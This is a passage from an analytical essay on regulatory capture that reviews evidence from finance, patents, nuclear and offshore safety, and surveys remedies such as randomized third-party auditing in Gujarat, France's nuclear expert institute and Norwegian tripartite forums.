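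A one-time survey can show how people differ, but it is poor evidence of what caused the differences. Working in a bank may lead people to identify with banks, or people who already admired banks may be more likely to work in one and stay longer. A supervisor who is unhappy and performing badly may also begin to identify with the industry because she hopes to return to it.

The performance measure is a more serious limitation. Veltrop and de Haan write that supervisors from the industry are more lenient, but they did not measure leniency. They asked whether people completed their duties, and a supervisor can finish every task on time and still accept the bank's view of every risk. The average score was 6.1 out of 7, and the scores correlated at only 0.17 with respondents' formal evaluations.

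Veltrop and de Haan also conclude that identification with the industry does not change with time at the agency, so rotating staff or making them wait between jobs would do little good. But in their own regression, supervisors who had served longer identified with the sector slightly more (0.14 of a standard deviation), after allowing for past employment. Regular contact may have drawn them closer to the firms, as Kwak would expect, or the agencies may have hired different kinds of people in earlier years.

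### Two accounts of the revolving door

The movement of staff between a regulator and its industry, known as the revolving door, could also affect officials who do not identify with the industry. According to Kwak, 148 former employees of American financial regulators registered as lobbyists from 2009 to mid-2010. In Japan, some nuclear officials retired into jobs at the power companies. One account of the revolving door is that officials go easy on firms that might hire them. The other is that officials are strict because they want to show their skill to firms looking for capable people, and that those who arrive from industry bring knowledge the regulator needs.

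The best evidence for leniency comes from patents. In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018) found that examiners at the US Patent and Trademark Office, who decide whether an invention deserves a patent, granted significantly more patents to firms that later hired them. The data covered over a million decisions, according to Marginal Revolution's *Revolving Door Patent Examiners* (2018).

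This leniency could have an innocent explanation, because an examiner who admires a firm's inventions might both approve them and want to work there. Tabakovic and Wollmann explain how they tested this in a summary for the Cato Institute. People often choose jobs partly by location, so an examiner who hopes to move to a particular city has a reason to please several firms there. The two researchers therefore looked at other firms near the one that hired the examiner, excluding applications from firms that had hired that examiner, and found much of the same leniency. An examiner might still favour a technology concentrated in one city, but that would not easily explain why the effect was strongest in years when firms were hiring examiners and weaker in recessions.

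The patents these examiners granted also had broader claims and received fewer citations from later patents, a common sign of lower quality. Tabakovic and Wollmann write in VoxEU's *Revolving doors and regulatory capture* that capture is the most likely explanation.

*The revolving door and the SEC's enforcement outcomes* (Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues, 2015) mostly supports the opposite explanation. It tracks the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts. Lawyers who later joined law firms that defend such cases had generally achieved tougher results at the SEC. But in some groups of lawyers, the pattern looked more like an attempt to win favour.

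The two studies may have found different results because the future employers were different. A firm that applies for patents gains directly from a lenient examiner. A law firm that defends companies against the SEC does not suffer when the SEC is strict, and may get more clients. Safety regulation has both kinds of employer. An inspector who hopes to work for an oil company has a reason to avoid closing its platform. But an inspector who hopes to join a consultancy that writes safety cases might do better by showing that she is good at finding their weaknesses.

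Officials who come from industry can bring both knowledge of it and sympathy for it. Veltrop and de Haan cite Jeffrey Cohen's study of the Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephones. The study found that between 1955 and 1974, commissioners with industry experience supported industry interests more than others did throughout their time in office. They may have been biased, or they may have understood better which rules were unworkable. It is impossible to tell which from the votes alone, without also judging whether the industry was right.

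### How far the evidence applies to physical hazards

Most of this evidence comes from finance, including nearly all of Kwak's examples, the Dutch survey, the research on SEC lawyers and the insurance case. The patent and broadcasting studies and Li's ethnography of digital trade cover other fields, but none of them concerns physical danger.

Evidence from high-hazard industries is mostly anecdotal. The inspector at Lake Charles examined a company's platforms four times while negotiating a job with it, which is the kind of situation the patent study gives most reason to worry about. But his case cannot show how he would have behaved without the prospect of a job. *Is a good reputation a dangerous thing?* examined the culture of a British regulator of a high-risk industry, using 68 documents, 19 interviews, nine focus groups and seven observations. It identified the regulator's core values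 as process orientation, professionalism and independence. This fits the Dutch finding about professional identity, but the study did not test whether officials who held these values were better at resisting industry influence.

Some of the conditions that Kwak thinks favour cultural capture are present in high-hazard industries. The subjects are highly technical, and regulators often share training and friends with the people they inspect. The French nuclear experts, for example, had attended the same schools. But few refinery managers have the prestige that bankers had in 2005, and officials may join a safety regulator because they want to prevent deaths. Kwak told ProMarket that people go to work at the Environmental Protection Agency to protect the environment and see their interests as opposed to the industry's, while bank regulators before the financial crisis thought their mission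 matched the banks'.

Leniency is also harder to measure in safety regulation than in patent examination. Tabakovic and Wollmann could compare huge numbers of similar patent decisions and check how often other inventors later cited each patent. A safety inspector makes far fewer decisions, about equipment that differs from site to site, and a bad decision may have no visible result for decades. Injury statistics would not solve this problem, since BP's injury rate was falling before the Texas City explosion.

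Identifying with the industry may also mean something different where the work is dangerous. An inspector who used to work on an oil platform may feel loyal to the company, which wants to keep producing, or to the crew, who could be killed in an explosion. Loyalty to the crew could make her stricter, unless they fear for their jobs more than for their safety. A survey that asked only how strongly she identified with "the oil industry", as the Dutch survey asked about the financial sector, would not distinguish between these loyalties.

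## How researchers test for capture, and what the numbers show

Safety inspectors make too few comparable decisions for a test like the one that exposed lenient patent examiners. Researchers have therefore looked for industry influence in other records, such as inspection reports, companies' political spending, and the changes agencies make to draft rules. In each case, they have to account for the possibility that the industry got what it wanted because its position was correct.

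### Why benefit to industry proves little

American regulators limited cotton dust in textile mills. By 1992 the large mills had complied, and the economist W. Kip Viscusi noticed that they no longer asked for changes to the rule. He presumed they liked it because the cost of complying kept new competitors out. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could also have lasted because American institutions make any policy hard to change, or because the public supported it. Cotton dust damages the lungs, so the rule may have protected both the workers and the large mills' profits.

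Viscusi used the method Stigler had recommended, which is to find out who gains from a policy and infer its purpose from that. The economist Roger Noll pointed out that every regulation moves income from some people to others, so a search for winners is "virtually certain to succeed" whether or not anyone captured the regulator.

Accident inquiries have a different weakness, because they study only failures. Suppose that inspectors are friendly with managers at 80 of 100 plants, and that accidents happen at four of those 80 and at one of the other 20. The accident rate is 5 per cent in both groups, but inquiries would find friendly inspectors at four of the five plants that had accidents, which would make friendliness look like a cause. The comparison between Fukushima Daiichi and Onagawa is valuable because it includes a plant that survived.

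Carpenter and Moss turn their definition of capture into three tests. A researcher must first set out what the public interest required, then show that policy shifted away from it and towards the industry's interest, and finally show that deliberate action by the industry plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

The third test is hard to meet even in famous cases. Carpenter and Moss think the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept new airlines out of the American market for decades, comes closest to passing all three tests, but they still find the industry's part hard to prove. Another classic case is the Federal Radio Commission's 1927 decision not to open more frequencies to broadcasters, which capture theorists blamed on established stations that wanted to shut out rivals. Wallach recounts that David Moss and Jonathan Decker reexamined the historical record and found that radio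 engineers, manufacturers and amateurs had opposed the expansion, while some broadcasters were among its strongest supporters.

Carpenter and Moss accept that such strict tests will miss some real cases. That is reasonable for a scholar deciding what to publish. A government deciding whether inspectors may accept shooting trips from oil companies can act on weaker evidence, because an unnecessary ban does little harm.

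### Political money and nuclear inspections

The best-known statistical study of industry influence on a safety regulator is *Flexing Muscle* (Gordon and Hafer, 2005), which covers American nuclear plants. Gordon and Hafer argued that companies spend money on politics partly to show regulators that they are willing to fight. A regulator may then leave a company alone even if it has no sympathy for the company and has received nothing from it.

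Suppose an inspector has one week and can visit only one of two plants. She would find four violations at plant A, but its owner would get three of them withdrawn with help from friends in Congress. She would find two at plant B, whose owner would correct both. If she wants to get as many violations corrected as possible, she should visit plant B. Plant A's managers can then be less careful, because they expect fewer visits.

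Gordon and Hafer's mathematical model has an equilibrium in which large political donors comply less than small ones, yet the regulator monitors them less. It also predicts that companies with publicly visible problems will cut their political spending, presumably because a regulator can hardly overlook problems the public can see. Gordon and Hafer tested both predictions using the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's inspection data for 63 privately operated plants and data on the parent companies' political spending. They found strong evidence for the first prediction and qualified support for the second.

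Good management, the usual innocent explanation for light inspection, does not fit plants that comply less than others. But the influence could partly run the other way. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* found that American electric utilities gave more to state politicians between 1999 and 2010 when they faced more opposition in regulatory hearings. A company with a troublesome plant might likewise spend more because it expects trouble. This could explain why large spenders comply less, but not why the commission inspects them less.

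The study provides much of the evidence needed to meet the second and third tests. It does not establish how much inspection the public interest required, or whether the missing visits made an accident more likely. Parent companies also spend money to influence taxes and electricity prices, so a regulator may have been reacting to political influence that the company had built up for other purposes. Gordon and Hafer are also the researchers who attributed American mine inspectors' leniency to party politics, so they do not treat all leniency as capture.

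### Violations that nobody recorded

Inspectors record only the violations they notice, and any study of compliance has to account for this. Suppose two plants each have six violations on file. If the inspector at the first plant catches 60 per cent of violations and the inspector at the second catches 30 per cent, the first plant had 10 violations and the second had 20.

In *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants* (1989), the economist Jonathan Feinstein used a statistical model to jointly estimate the probability that a plant is breaking a rule and the probability that the inspector will detect it. He found that detection rates differed considerably among inspectors.

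The basic idea is to compare different inspectors at the same plants. If one inspector finds six violations at plant A and three at plant B, while a colleague finds four and two, then the first inspector probably catches 50% more than the second, and plant A probably has twice as many violations as plant B. A researcher can't tell from these ratios how many violations both inspectors missed. Estimating that number requires assumptions about how the probabilities behave, and the estimate depends on which assumptions the researcher makes.

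Feinstein's method is relevant to Gordon and Hafer's result because, if the commission inspects large donors less, more of their violations will go unrecorded. A simple count would then make their plants look more compliant than they are, and the true gap in compliance could be wider than the recorded one.

But a model of this kind uses differences between inspectors and between plants to estimate detection, so it cannot reveal a fault that every inspector misses, such as the residue in the relief valves. It also covers only violations of existing rules. Fukushima Daiichi's low sea defences would not have appeared as a violation if the regulator had accepted the wave height they were designed for.

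### Do public comments change the rules?

American agencies take public comments on most proposed rules before issuing a final version, so researchers can compare the draft, the changes commenters requested and the final rule. Participation is often lopsided. Rossi and Stack (2023) note that in many rulemakings, no individual citizens or labour, consumer or environmental groups comment.

*Interest Groups in the Rule-Making Process* (1998), one of the early studies, by the political scientist Marissa Golden, found little undue business influence. But *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) analysed more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001, and found that business commenters influenced the content of final rules while other commenters did not. Business influence also grew with businesses' share of the commenters.

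Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) raises doubts about how much agencies respond to anyone. Love examined 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023 and found that in about two thirds of cases where an agency cited a comment, it had not changed the binding text. According to Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Love found that agencies often cite comments they reject, particularly from well-resourced groups. He argues that they do this to build a record that will stand up in court while keeping their freedom to decide. Holm and Goodwin (2025), in *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, report that organised interests likewise submit massive comments that seem aimed at "packing the record" for later lawsuits.

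In *Who Gets Heeded?*, Fan and Yao (2026) divided Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules into separate obligations, such as a deadline or an emission limit, and used language models to match comments to them. The 29 rulemakings that yielded usable results contained 12,243 proposed obligations, and commenters addressed only 684 of them. The agency revised 69 per cent of the obligations that five or more commenters had addressed and 51.5 per cent of the rest, which implies about 6,300 revisions in total. Even if the agency had revised all 684 obligations that drew a comment, they would account for only 11 per cent of the revisions, so something other than comments probably drives most changes.

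This result is less secure than it looks. More than half of the comments in Fan and Yao's full collection consisted only of attached files, a format many organisations use, and Fan and Yao recovered the text of just 1,634 attachments. They could therefore have counted an obligation as unaddressed even if a trade association had written ten pages about it. Their software was also inaccurate at measuring how much obligations had changed. It classed 58 of 116 heavily discussed obligations as merely reworded, whereas human readers put only 15 in that group. Within a single rulemaking, Fan and Yao could not tell whether discussed obligations changed more often than others.

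### Why the comment studies disagree

These studies cover different agencies and years, and they also count different things. Suppose a draft rule on chemical storage contains 100 obligations. The industry wants three of them relaxed, including a costly pressure limit, and gets all three. The agency rewrites 40 others for its own reasons. It cites 30 comments in its explanation, but only 10 of those citations come with a change. Researchers could correctly report three different results for this rule. One who asks whether the final rule moved towards the industry will find that the industry won. One who counts revised obligations will find that the industry asked for only 3 of the 43 changes. One who counts citations will find that the agency made no change in response to two thirds of the comments it cited.

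The pressure limit may matter more to the public than the 40 rewritten obligations combined, but a count cannot show this. The Mercatus Center's *When Will They Listen?* found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised about rules with a large economic impact. Agencies did so more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer wording, and significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy. An agency can therefore make many of the requested changes while conceding little on policy.

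The mix of commenters may help explain why Golden and the Yackees disagreed. If business influence depends on how far businesses outnumber other commenters, a sample of rules with a more even mix should show less business influence.

All comparisons of draft rules with final rules also have a weakness, because the draft may not reflect what the agency originally wanted. Suppose an agency wants a limit of 20 units but proposes 10 to leave room for concessions. When it settles on 20, industry appears to have doubled the limit, although the agency got what it wanted. Now suppose the agency wanted 10, but companies privately persuaded it to propose 20. If it receives a few comments and keeps the limit at 20, the comparison misses the influence companies had before the proposal.

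Industry can also seek changes at the White House, where the Office of Management and Budget reviews important rules. *Influence and the Administrative Process* (Haeder and Yackee, 2015) examines more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but not when only public interest groups did. This is stronger evidence of a business advantage than most comment studies offer, though business groups may choose to lobby on the rules they have the best chance of changing. The study uses a statistical model to correct for this, but the correction depends on the model's assumptions.

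Commenters who succeed seem to do so mostly by providing information. Libgober and Rashin hand-coded comments on high-stakes financial rules for *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* and found very few threats to involve the courts or Congress. In *Why Comment?*, Kinnard (2026) found that American securities regulators responded more to well-made comments from members of Congress than to comments from powerful members. Former EPA officials told researchers that they valued data and technical recommendations.

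This may be good government, but a company that holds most of the data can win in such a system without threatening anyone, as the economic models predict. Checking the quality of the evidence is one way to tell a good argument from an advantage in resources. Tran and colleagues cite a study of tobacco rules in which opponents relied more than supporters did on sources that had conflicts of interest or had not been peer reviewed.

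### Agencies that resisted, and rules that may be too strict

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar describes three public health agencies that overcame concerted industry opposition, and credits their reputations for neutral, scientific competence. One was the Food and Drug Administration, which tried to regulate tobacco in the 1990s and later received that power through a law passed by Congress. Wallach objects that Philip Morris, the largest cigarette company, had lobbied for the law in the 2000s, possibly to keep out new competitors. Noll's warning applies to resistance as well as to capture, since a determined observer can usually find a company that gained from a regulation.

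The end of airline and trucking regulation is harder to reconcile with capture theory. Wallach draws on *The Politics of Deregulation* (1985), by Martha Derthick and Paul Quirk, which describes how the heads of the commissions that critics called captured accepted the criticism and began to dismantle their own rules. Congress followed, and the industries put up surprisingly little resistance. If the Civil Aeronautics Board was the clearest case of capture, its change of course shows that even clear capture can end.

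Many critics think the nuclear power regulator has been too strict. Cohen (1979) reports that industry supporters claimed the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had set needlessly restrictive standards in response to uninformed public criticism, and that public participation delayed construction and raised costs. A regulator could plausibly be biased this way because the public blames it for a meltdown but rarely for plants that never get built.

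*Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) compared the costs of 349 reactors in seven countries. Costs rose steeply in the United States but much less in many other countries, and in some periods they fell. Nuclear technology therefore need not become more expensive over time, which suggests that something about conditions in the United States caused the steep rise there. Regulation is one possible cause, but countries also differ in how far they standardise designs and how experienced their builders are.

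*Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates and colleagues, 2020) broke down the costs of building American plants. "Soft" costs such as supervising workers accounted for more than half of the increase between 1976 and 1987. The cost of containment buildings more than doubled between 1976 and 2017, only partly because of safety rules. But some supervision may exist because regulators demand proof that each weld is sound, so it is hard to separate the effects of regulation from those of poor management.

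The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, which campaigns against nuclear power, blames the technology itself. It points to two new reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, which were seven years late and $21 billion over budget. But the length of the delay doesn't show whether inspectors or builders caused it.

Whether an expensive rule is too strict also depends on how much harm it prevents. Suppose a safety system costs $100 million per reactor and a meltdown costs $200 billion. Over 40 years, the system prevents an average of $800 million in damage if it lowers the yearly chance of a meltdown by one in 10,000, but only $8 million if it lowers the chance by one in a million, so it is worth its cost only in the first case. As Ramana and Downer argued about the AP1000, nobody can measure such small probabilities directly. Critics who call the regulator too lax and those who call it too strict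 both need these probabilities, so both have trouble with Carpenter and Moss's first test.

Both could also be right about different decisions. A regulator might demand too much of a new reactor design while inspecting a politically powerful company's old plants too lightly. That company would have little reason to complain about either, since strict licensing also keeps out competitors.

### What each kind of study can detect

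| Study design | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Accident inquiry with power to demand documents | Who asked for leniency, and what officials knew | Whether the same relations exist where no accident happened |
| Political spending compared with inspections (Gordon and Hafer) | Lighter scrutiny of politically active companies | Whether the spending caused it, and whether danger increased |
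| Models of undetected violations (Feinstein) | Violations that some inspectors miss | Faults that all inspectors miss or that break no rule |
| Draft rules compared with final rules (Yackee and Yackee, Fan and Yao) | Late changes, and whose requests they match | What industry and agency settled before the draft, and whether the change was justified |
| Citations compared with changes in the text (Love) | Agencies that acknowledge comments without acting on them | Whether a change that followed a comment happened because of it |
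| Lobbying during White House review (Haeder and Yackee) | Changes associated with one-sided lobbying | Whether groups lobbied where they expected to win |
| Careers of officials (the patent and securities studies) | Different treatment of future employers | Influence on officials who never leave |
| Comparisons of construction costs | Whether costs rose along with regulation | Whether the added safety was worth the cost |

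The statistical designs cannot detect influence that leaves no decision to count. After the American Petroleum Institute persuaded the offshore regulator to wait for its voluntary standard, the agency took 13 years to propose a binding rule. During that time, researchers would have had no comments on a draft rule to study and no violations to count. The Japanese decision not to plan for long blackouts also left nothing to count, and it took a commission with legal powers to uncover the companies' part in it.

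Categories are even harder to study, because there may be no document to request. No company needs to lobby against a rule on valve residue if nobody has thought to propose one. To find such a gap, a researcher needs a comparison from outside the shared method, such as a country that uses a different test.

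## Ways to obtain expertise without depending on industry

A regulator is unlikely to notice a fault that its own method overlooks unless someone with different training, a different employer or a different interest examines the plant. Governments can bring in such people by changing who pays or employs experts, or who else takes part in decisions. They can also change who bears the loss after an accident, so that firms have more reason to use what they know.

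Le Coze and Journé's collection *The Regulator–Regulatee Relationship in High-Hazard Industry Sectors* lists four remedies for capture that scholars have debated for thirty years. "Super-bureaucrats" means designing better agencies, which can include changing how experts are paid and employed. "People power" brings lay people into decisions, and strict liability makes firms pay for the harm they cause. "Techno-regulation" uses equipment that prevents unsafe conduct, such as the dead man's handle, which stops an electric train when the driver lets go.

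Techno-regulation reduces what an inspector must know about the driver, but somebody still has to understand the device. The FAA, for example, depended on Boeing to learn how MCAS worked. Safer hardware can therefore shift a regulator's dependence from a machine's operators to its designers.

### Who pays: the Gujarat experiment

In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, ordered heavily polluting plants to submit a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured its pollution, and reported to the state's pollution control board. The plant chose and paid its auditor, though a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

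Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Textile plants were the most common in the sample, and a proper audit of one cost about 40,000 rupees, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement and reviewed them mostly as a formality.

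The researchers worked with the board to randomly assign about half of the 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat to a new system, which ran for two years.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned an auditor at random |
| Payment | The plant paid whatever price it had agreed | A central fund paid a fixed 45,000 rupees |
| Checks on the auditor | Very few | Engineering colleges repeated 20 per cent of the readings, without warning the plant |
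| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, the most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000 |

The researchers also had the colleges make unannounced visits to a sample of plants under the old system. At those plants, 29 per cent of audits falsely put a reading below the legal limit, often just below it. Under the new system, such false reports were 23 percentage points less common, a fall of about 80 per cent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more truthfully where the central fund paid them. The improvement therefore did not come just from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

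The plants then reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, probably because the board reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit. Better information might have reduced pollution much less if the board had been unable to impose penalties.

Duflo and colleagues could not measure the effect of each change separately, because every plant in the new system got all the changes. They found some non-experimental evidence that the accuracy bonus helped in the second year. They also had good reasons to expect the changes to depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, an auditor whose work was rechecked would still have to worry about losing clients by being strict. If the central fund paid too little, a randomly assigned auditor might still skip the measurements. And if nobody checked the audits,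 an auditor could keep the higher fee and also take a bribe.

The experiment is strong evidence that changing who pays auditors can reduce deliberate misreporting. It would be harder to repeat for a refinery's safety case. The colleges could check a reading by measuring the same pollutant at the same outlet a few days later, but nobody can check an estimate of the chance of an explosion that way. The colleges also tested for the same list of pollutants as the auditors, so both would have missed any other dangerous chemical.

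Random assignment can also mean that a plant's auditor is not the person who knows that kind of plant best. And whoever controls the central fund can weaken the system by cutting the fee until proper measurements are no longer profitable. When the study was published, the researchers knew of no enacted reform that had fundamentally changed the incentives of third-party auditors.

### Who employs: France's public institute

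A government can also employ the experts itself. In 2001 France created the Institute for Radiation Protection and Nuclear Safety (IRSN), a public body separate from the Atomic Energy Commission, which had included IRSN's predecessor. According to a report by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament, the Nuclear Safety Authority (ASN) made the regulatory decisions and IRSN was its main source of technical support. IRSN also supplied the public experts for the French technical dialogue.

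IRSN was much larger than ASN, the authority it advised. When the government decided to merge them, about 1,600 IRSN employees and 500 ASN officials were due to join the new body, according to a committee record of the Assemblée nationale. Few safety regulators can call on so many public experts. IRSN's experts were publicly employed, but they still relied on industry for some equipment. The trade union confederation Force Ouvrière notes that IRSN worked with EDF and the reactor builder Framatome when those companies had test facilities it lacked.

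The merger law of 21 May 2024 created the Authority for Nuclear Safety and Radiation Protection (ASNR), which began work on 1 January 2025. According to its title, the law is meant to meet the challenge of reviving the nuclear industry. Its supporters also argued that it would increase independence. One told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that IRSN would leave the government's supervision and join an independent authority, and that strict ethics rules would strengthen its independence from plant operators.

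Opponents feared that the experts would become dependent on the decision-makers. The trade union confederation CGT argued that the body deciding on a risk should not control the assessment that comes before the decision. This argument does not depend on the staff interests that the unions also had to defend. Suppose the experts advise an operator to replace a valve within six months and the regulator allows two years. If a separate institute publishes its advice, anyone can see the difference and ask for an explanation. In a merged body, a manager can settle the disagreement before anyone outside hears of it.

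The two sides worried about different pressures on the experts. Moving experts out of a government-supervised institute protects them from a minister, and keeping them separate from the regulator protects them from its leaders. A merged authority could still partly protect experts from its leaders by publishing their opinions before it makes decisions and letting them disagree openly.

In *2025, une première année de fonctionnement décisive au service de nos missions*, Gupta (2026), ASNR's director general, reports on the authority's first year. ASNR set rules for publishing expert opinions, and in December 2025 it established an ethics commission to advise on matters such as staff moving to and from industry. Gupta considers these moves essential because specialists are scarce and because staff mobility spreads technical knowledge and safety culture through the industry. He also wants ASNR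 to set clearer priorities and control how long its reviews take. This could remove needless delay but could leave experts less time to find what an operator has left out.

It is too early to tell whether the merger has made the experts more cautious about contradicting their employer. In March 2026, Gupta still had to present the reorganisation of the main technical departments to staff representatives. ASNR (2026) describes its in-house expertise as the basis of its technical autonomy, but this is a self-assessment. Foreign regulators are due to review the authority in 2027.

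One transfer went against the reform's official aim. IRSN had supplied about 1.5 million badges a year to measure workers' exposure to radiation, and the reform gave this service to the Atomic Energy Commission, which runs its own nuclear installations.

### Inspectors who work at the plant

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations its own inspectors at nuclear power plants, normally at least two per site. These resident inspectors can walk through the plant, visit the control room and watch repairs, so they do not have to wait for the owner's report. This gives the regulator some of the everyday knowledge that operators have.

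Stationing inspectors at a plant also creates the daily contact that Kwak thinks can make officials deferential. The commission has therefore long limited an inspector's stay at one site, and for many years the limit was seven years. The regulator loses some knowledge with each rotation, because the new inspector has to learn the plant's equipment and its history of faults. Inspectors can still form friendships with plant staff in seven years, and a shorter limit would reduce that risk, but then more inspectors would still be learning the plant.

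In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had resident inspectors at the plant throughout the years of corrosion. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, later found that the commission had inspected the plant less because it considered the owner a good performer. The commission had also known that such corrosion was possible, but had not treated it as an immediate concern or adapted its inspections to look for it.

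Inspectors at the site could have seen signs of the leak, but their agency had given them little reason to treat those signs as urgent. This is enough to explain the failure, without assuming friendship or a lack of access. Rotating inspectors would not have helped if the replacements had followed the same inspection programme.

### Who else is in the room: unions and the public

Norway gives trade unions a regular place in offshore safety policy through tripartite forums, which Preben Lindøe describes in Le Coze and Journé's collection. Since 1986 the regulator, companies and unions have discussed new rules in a Regulatory Forum, and in 2000 they added a Safety Forum for wider problems. Elected safety representatives can also stop work that puts lives in immediate danger, without financial consequences for themselves.

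The Safety Forum grew out of a dispute over how safety and working conditions had changed after a period of cost-cutting. Companies claimed that they had never been better, while unions, strongly supported by the regulator, claimed that they had deteriorated. The parties then worked with research institutes on a yearly survey of risk, using agreed indicators that included near misses and workers' own perception of danger. With several indicators to consider, the regulator could not easily be reassured by a single favourable statistic, as it had been by BP's injury rate. By 2021, a joint training programme had also taught the regulations to more than 16,000 people, which gave more of them the vocabulary to take part.

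In the same collection, Ulla Forseth describes how the regulator brought a controversial new well design to the other parties, and all of them joined it in vetoing the design. Unions and companies can therefore help a regulator refuse a proposal. It is unclear whether the regulator would have approved the design without them, and the Auditor General still found it too reluctant to use strong sanctions. Jacob Kringen likewise found "a considerable degree of complicity" between officials and companies in his fieldwork thesis on the regulator, *Culture and Control* (2008). But he thought this had to be understood alongside the companies' fear of becoming less attractive as licence holders, which gave them a strong reason to cooperate.

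Tripartism also affects what the parties discuss, because extra participants bring their own priorities as well as extra knowledge. Sabel, Herrigel and Kristensen (2015), in *Regulation under Uncertainty*, argue that Norwegian unions favoured familiar questions of workplace safety. The parties disputed the design of lifeboats and the position of fire hoses for years. These things matter in an emergency, but the disputes took attention away from the organisational failures that could cause a blowout.

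The Norwegian forums differ from the tripartism that Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed in *Responsive Regulation* (1992). They wanted to give public interest groups a formal part in regulation. A group would see all the information available to the regulator, join the regulator's negotiations with the firm, and have the same right as the regulator to take the firm to court. They thought regulators often get better results by cooperating with firms than by constantly punishing them, but that long cooperation also gives firms a chance to capture regulators. If a regulator failed to punish a cheating firm, a group with these powers could expose the regulator or punish the firm directly.

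Firms can try to capture the group too, for example by funding it or flattering its leaders. Ayres and Braithwaite proposed letting rival groups compete for the position, so that a group that became too friendly with firms could lose it. Even so, a firm may tell the regulator less if a campaigner reads the file. Involving a group also takes time, and a group that rejects every compromise could end the cooperation it was supposed to protect. Wagner's problem of unread files would remain unless somebody paid for the group's engineers.

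Citizen panels bring in people who represent no organisation. Members typically hear from experts, question them and make recommendations, as British panels did on genetically modified food in the late 1990s. They cannot judge technical matters such as whether a weld is sound, but they can ask how much risk is acceptable and why a test leaves something out. Their influence depends on who chooses the question and the experts they hear from. The British government's Red Tape Challenge, for example, invited anyone to comment online on existing rules from 2011 to 2014, but the government had set it up to find rules to cut.

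France has made public participation in nuclear safety more permanent, with local information committees around its sites. In *20 ans de la loi relative à la transparence* (June 2026), ASNR, HCTISN (the national committee on nuclear transparency) and ANCCLI (which represents the local committees) praised the 2006 law behind this system for its lasting importance to transparency. Their praise is weak evidence that the committees influence decisions, because all three institutions owe their existence or legal standing to that law or its successors.

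### Who bears the loss: liability and insurance

Under strict liability, a firm must pay for the damage it causes even if nobody proves that it was careless. A regulator then needs to know less, because the firm has a reason to act on its own knowledge. Suppose a precaution costs $10 million and lowers the chance of a $2 billion accident by one percentage point over a plant's lifetime. It prevents an average of $20 million in damage, so a firm that would have to pay for all of it should take the precaution. But if the firm has only $500 million to lose, the precaution saves it an average of $5 million, so it has no financial reason to spend $10 million.

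Compulsory insurance can narrow this gap. An insurer that would have to pay the full $2 billion could charge more for a plant without the precaution and send its own engineers to check. But it would still need much of the firm's data, and it might have few past accidents to base its prices on.

Legislatures often limit liability because full liability could bankrupt the industry or leave it unable to buy insurance. The United States has capped liability for nuclear accidents since 1957. At the time of the Deepwater Horizon blowout, federal law generally limited an offshore operator's liability for economic damage to $75 million, in addition to clean-up costs, although BP waived the limit. A lower cap can help a company as much as a weaker safety rule, and few voters are likely to notice it.

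Japan did not cap liability for nuclear accidents, but TEPCO still did not build new tsunami defences. After the Fukushima accident, the company could not pay all the claims by itself, so the state provided money to continue compensation. The public bears part of the loss from a disaster of that size, regardless of liability law.

Liability can also reduce what a regulator learns. A company's lawyer may advise engineers not to write down a near miss if a victim could later use the document in court.

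Sabel and colleagues object that Norway's strict liability rules had not produced the results economists expect. They point to serious near misses at the Snorre A platform in 2004 and in the Gullfaks field in 2010. They write that only a favourable wind prevented a catastrophe at Gullfaks. These cases show that liability was not enough, but not that it had no effect. A near miss leaves few victims to compensate, and there might have been more near misses without liability.

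### Learning from reported incidents

Consulting a different expert works only if somebody already understands the hazard. Sabel and colleagues argue that often nobody does when several companies combine new equipment, because neither the regulator nor any one firm can foresee how the parts will interact. Old statistics may not help either. There were about 50,000 offshore wells in the Gulf of Mexico, but only 41 were high-pressure, high-temperature wells like Macondo. If one of those 41 blows out, an analyst could estimate the blowout rate at 1 in 50,000 or 1 in 41, depending on which wells she thinks are comparable.

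They therefore propose that regulators require firms to report small failures, trace the causes, warn others who might have the same problem, and change their equipment or procedures. American airlines began a programme of this kind in 1997. Employees report their own departures from procedure in return for lenient treatment, and a committee representing the airline, the FAA and the employee's union agrees on what to do. If the committee cannot agree, the FAA decides. The regulator gives up some opportunities to punish, but it learns of mistakes that neither its inspectors nor the airline's managers would otherwise have seen.

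Norway's oil industry studied 33 gas leaks that occurred between 2008 and 2012. About 20 per cent were caused by equipment failure, and about 60 per cent followed manual work on the equipment. In 59 per cent of the cases involving manual work, the error was made during preparation, for example because workers had an out-of-date drawing. In 27 per cent, it was made during the work itself. An inspector who examined the valves, or watched the workers follow their instructions correctly, could easily have missed the most common cause.

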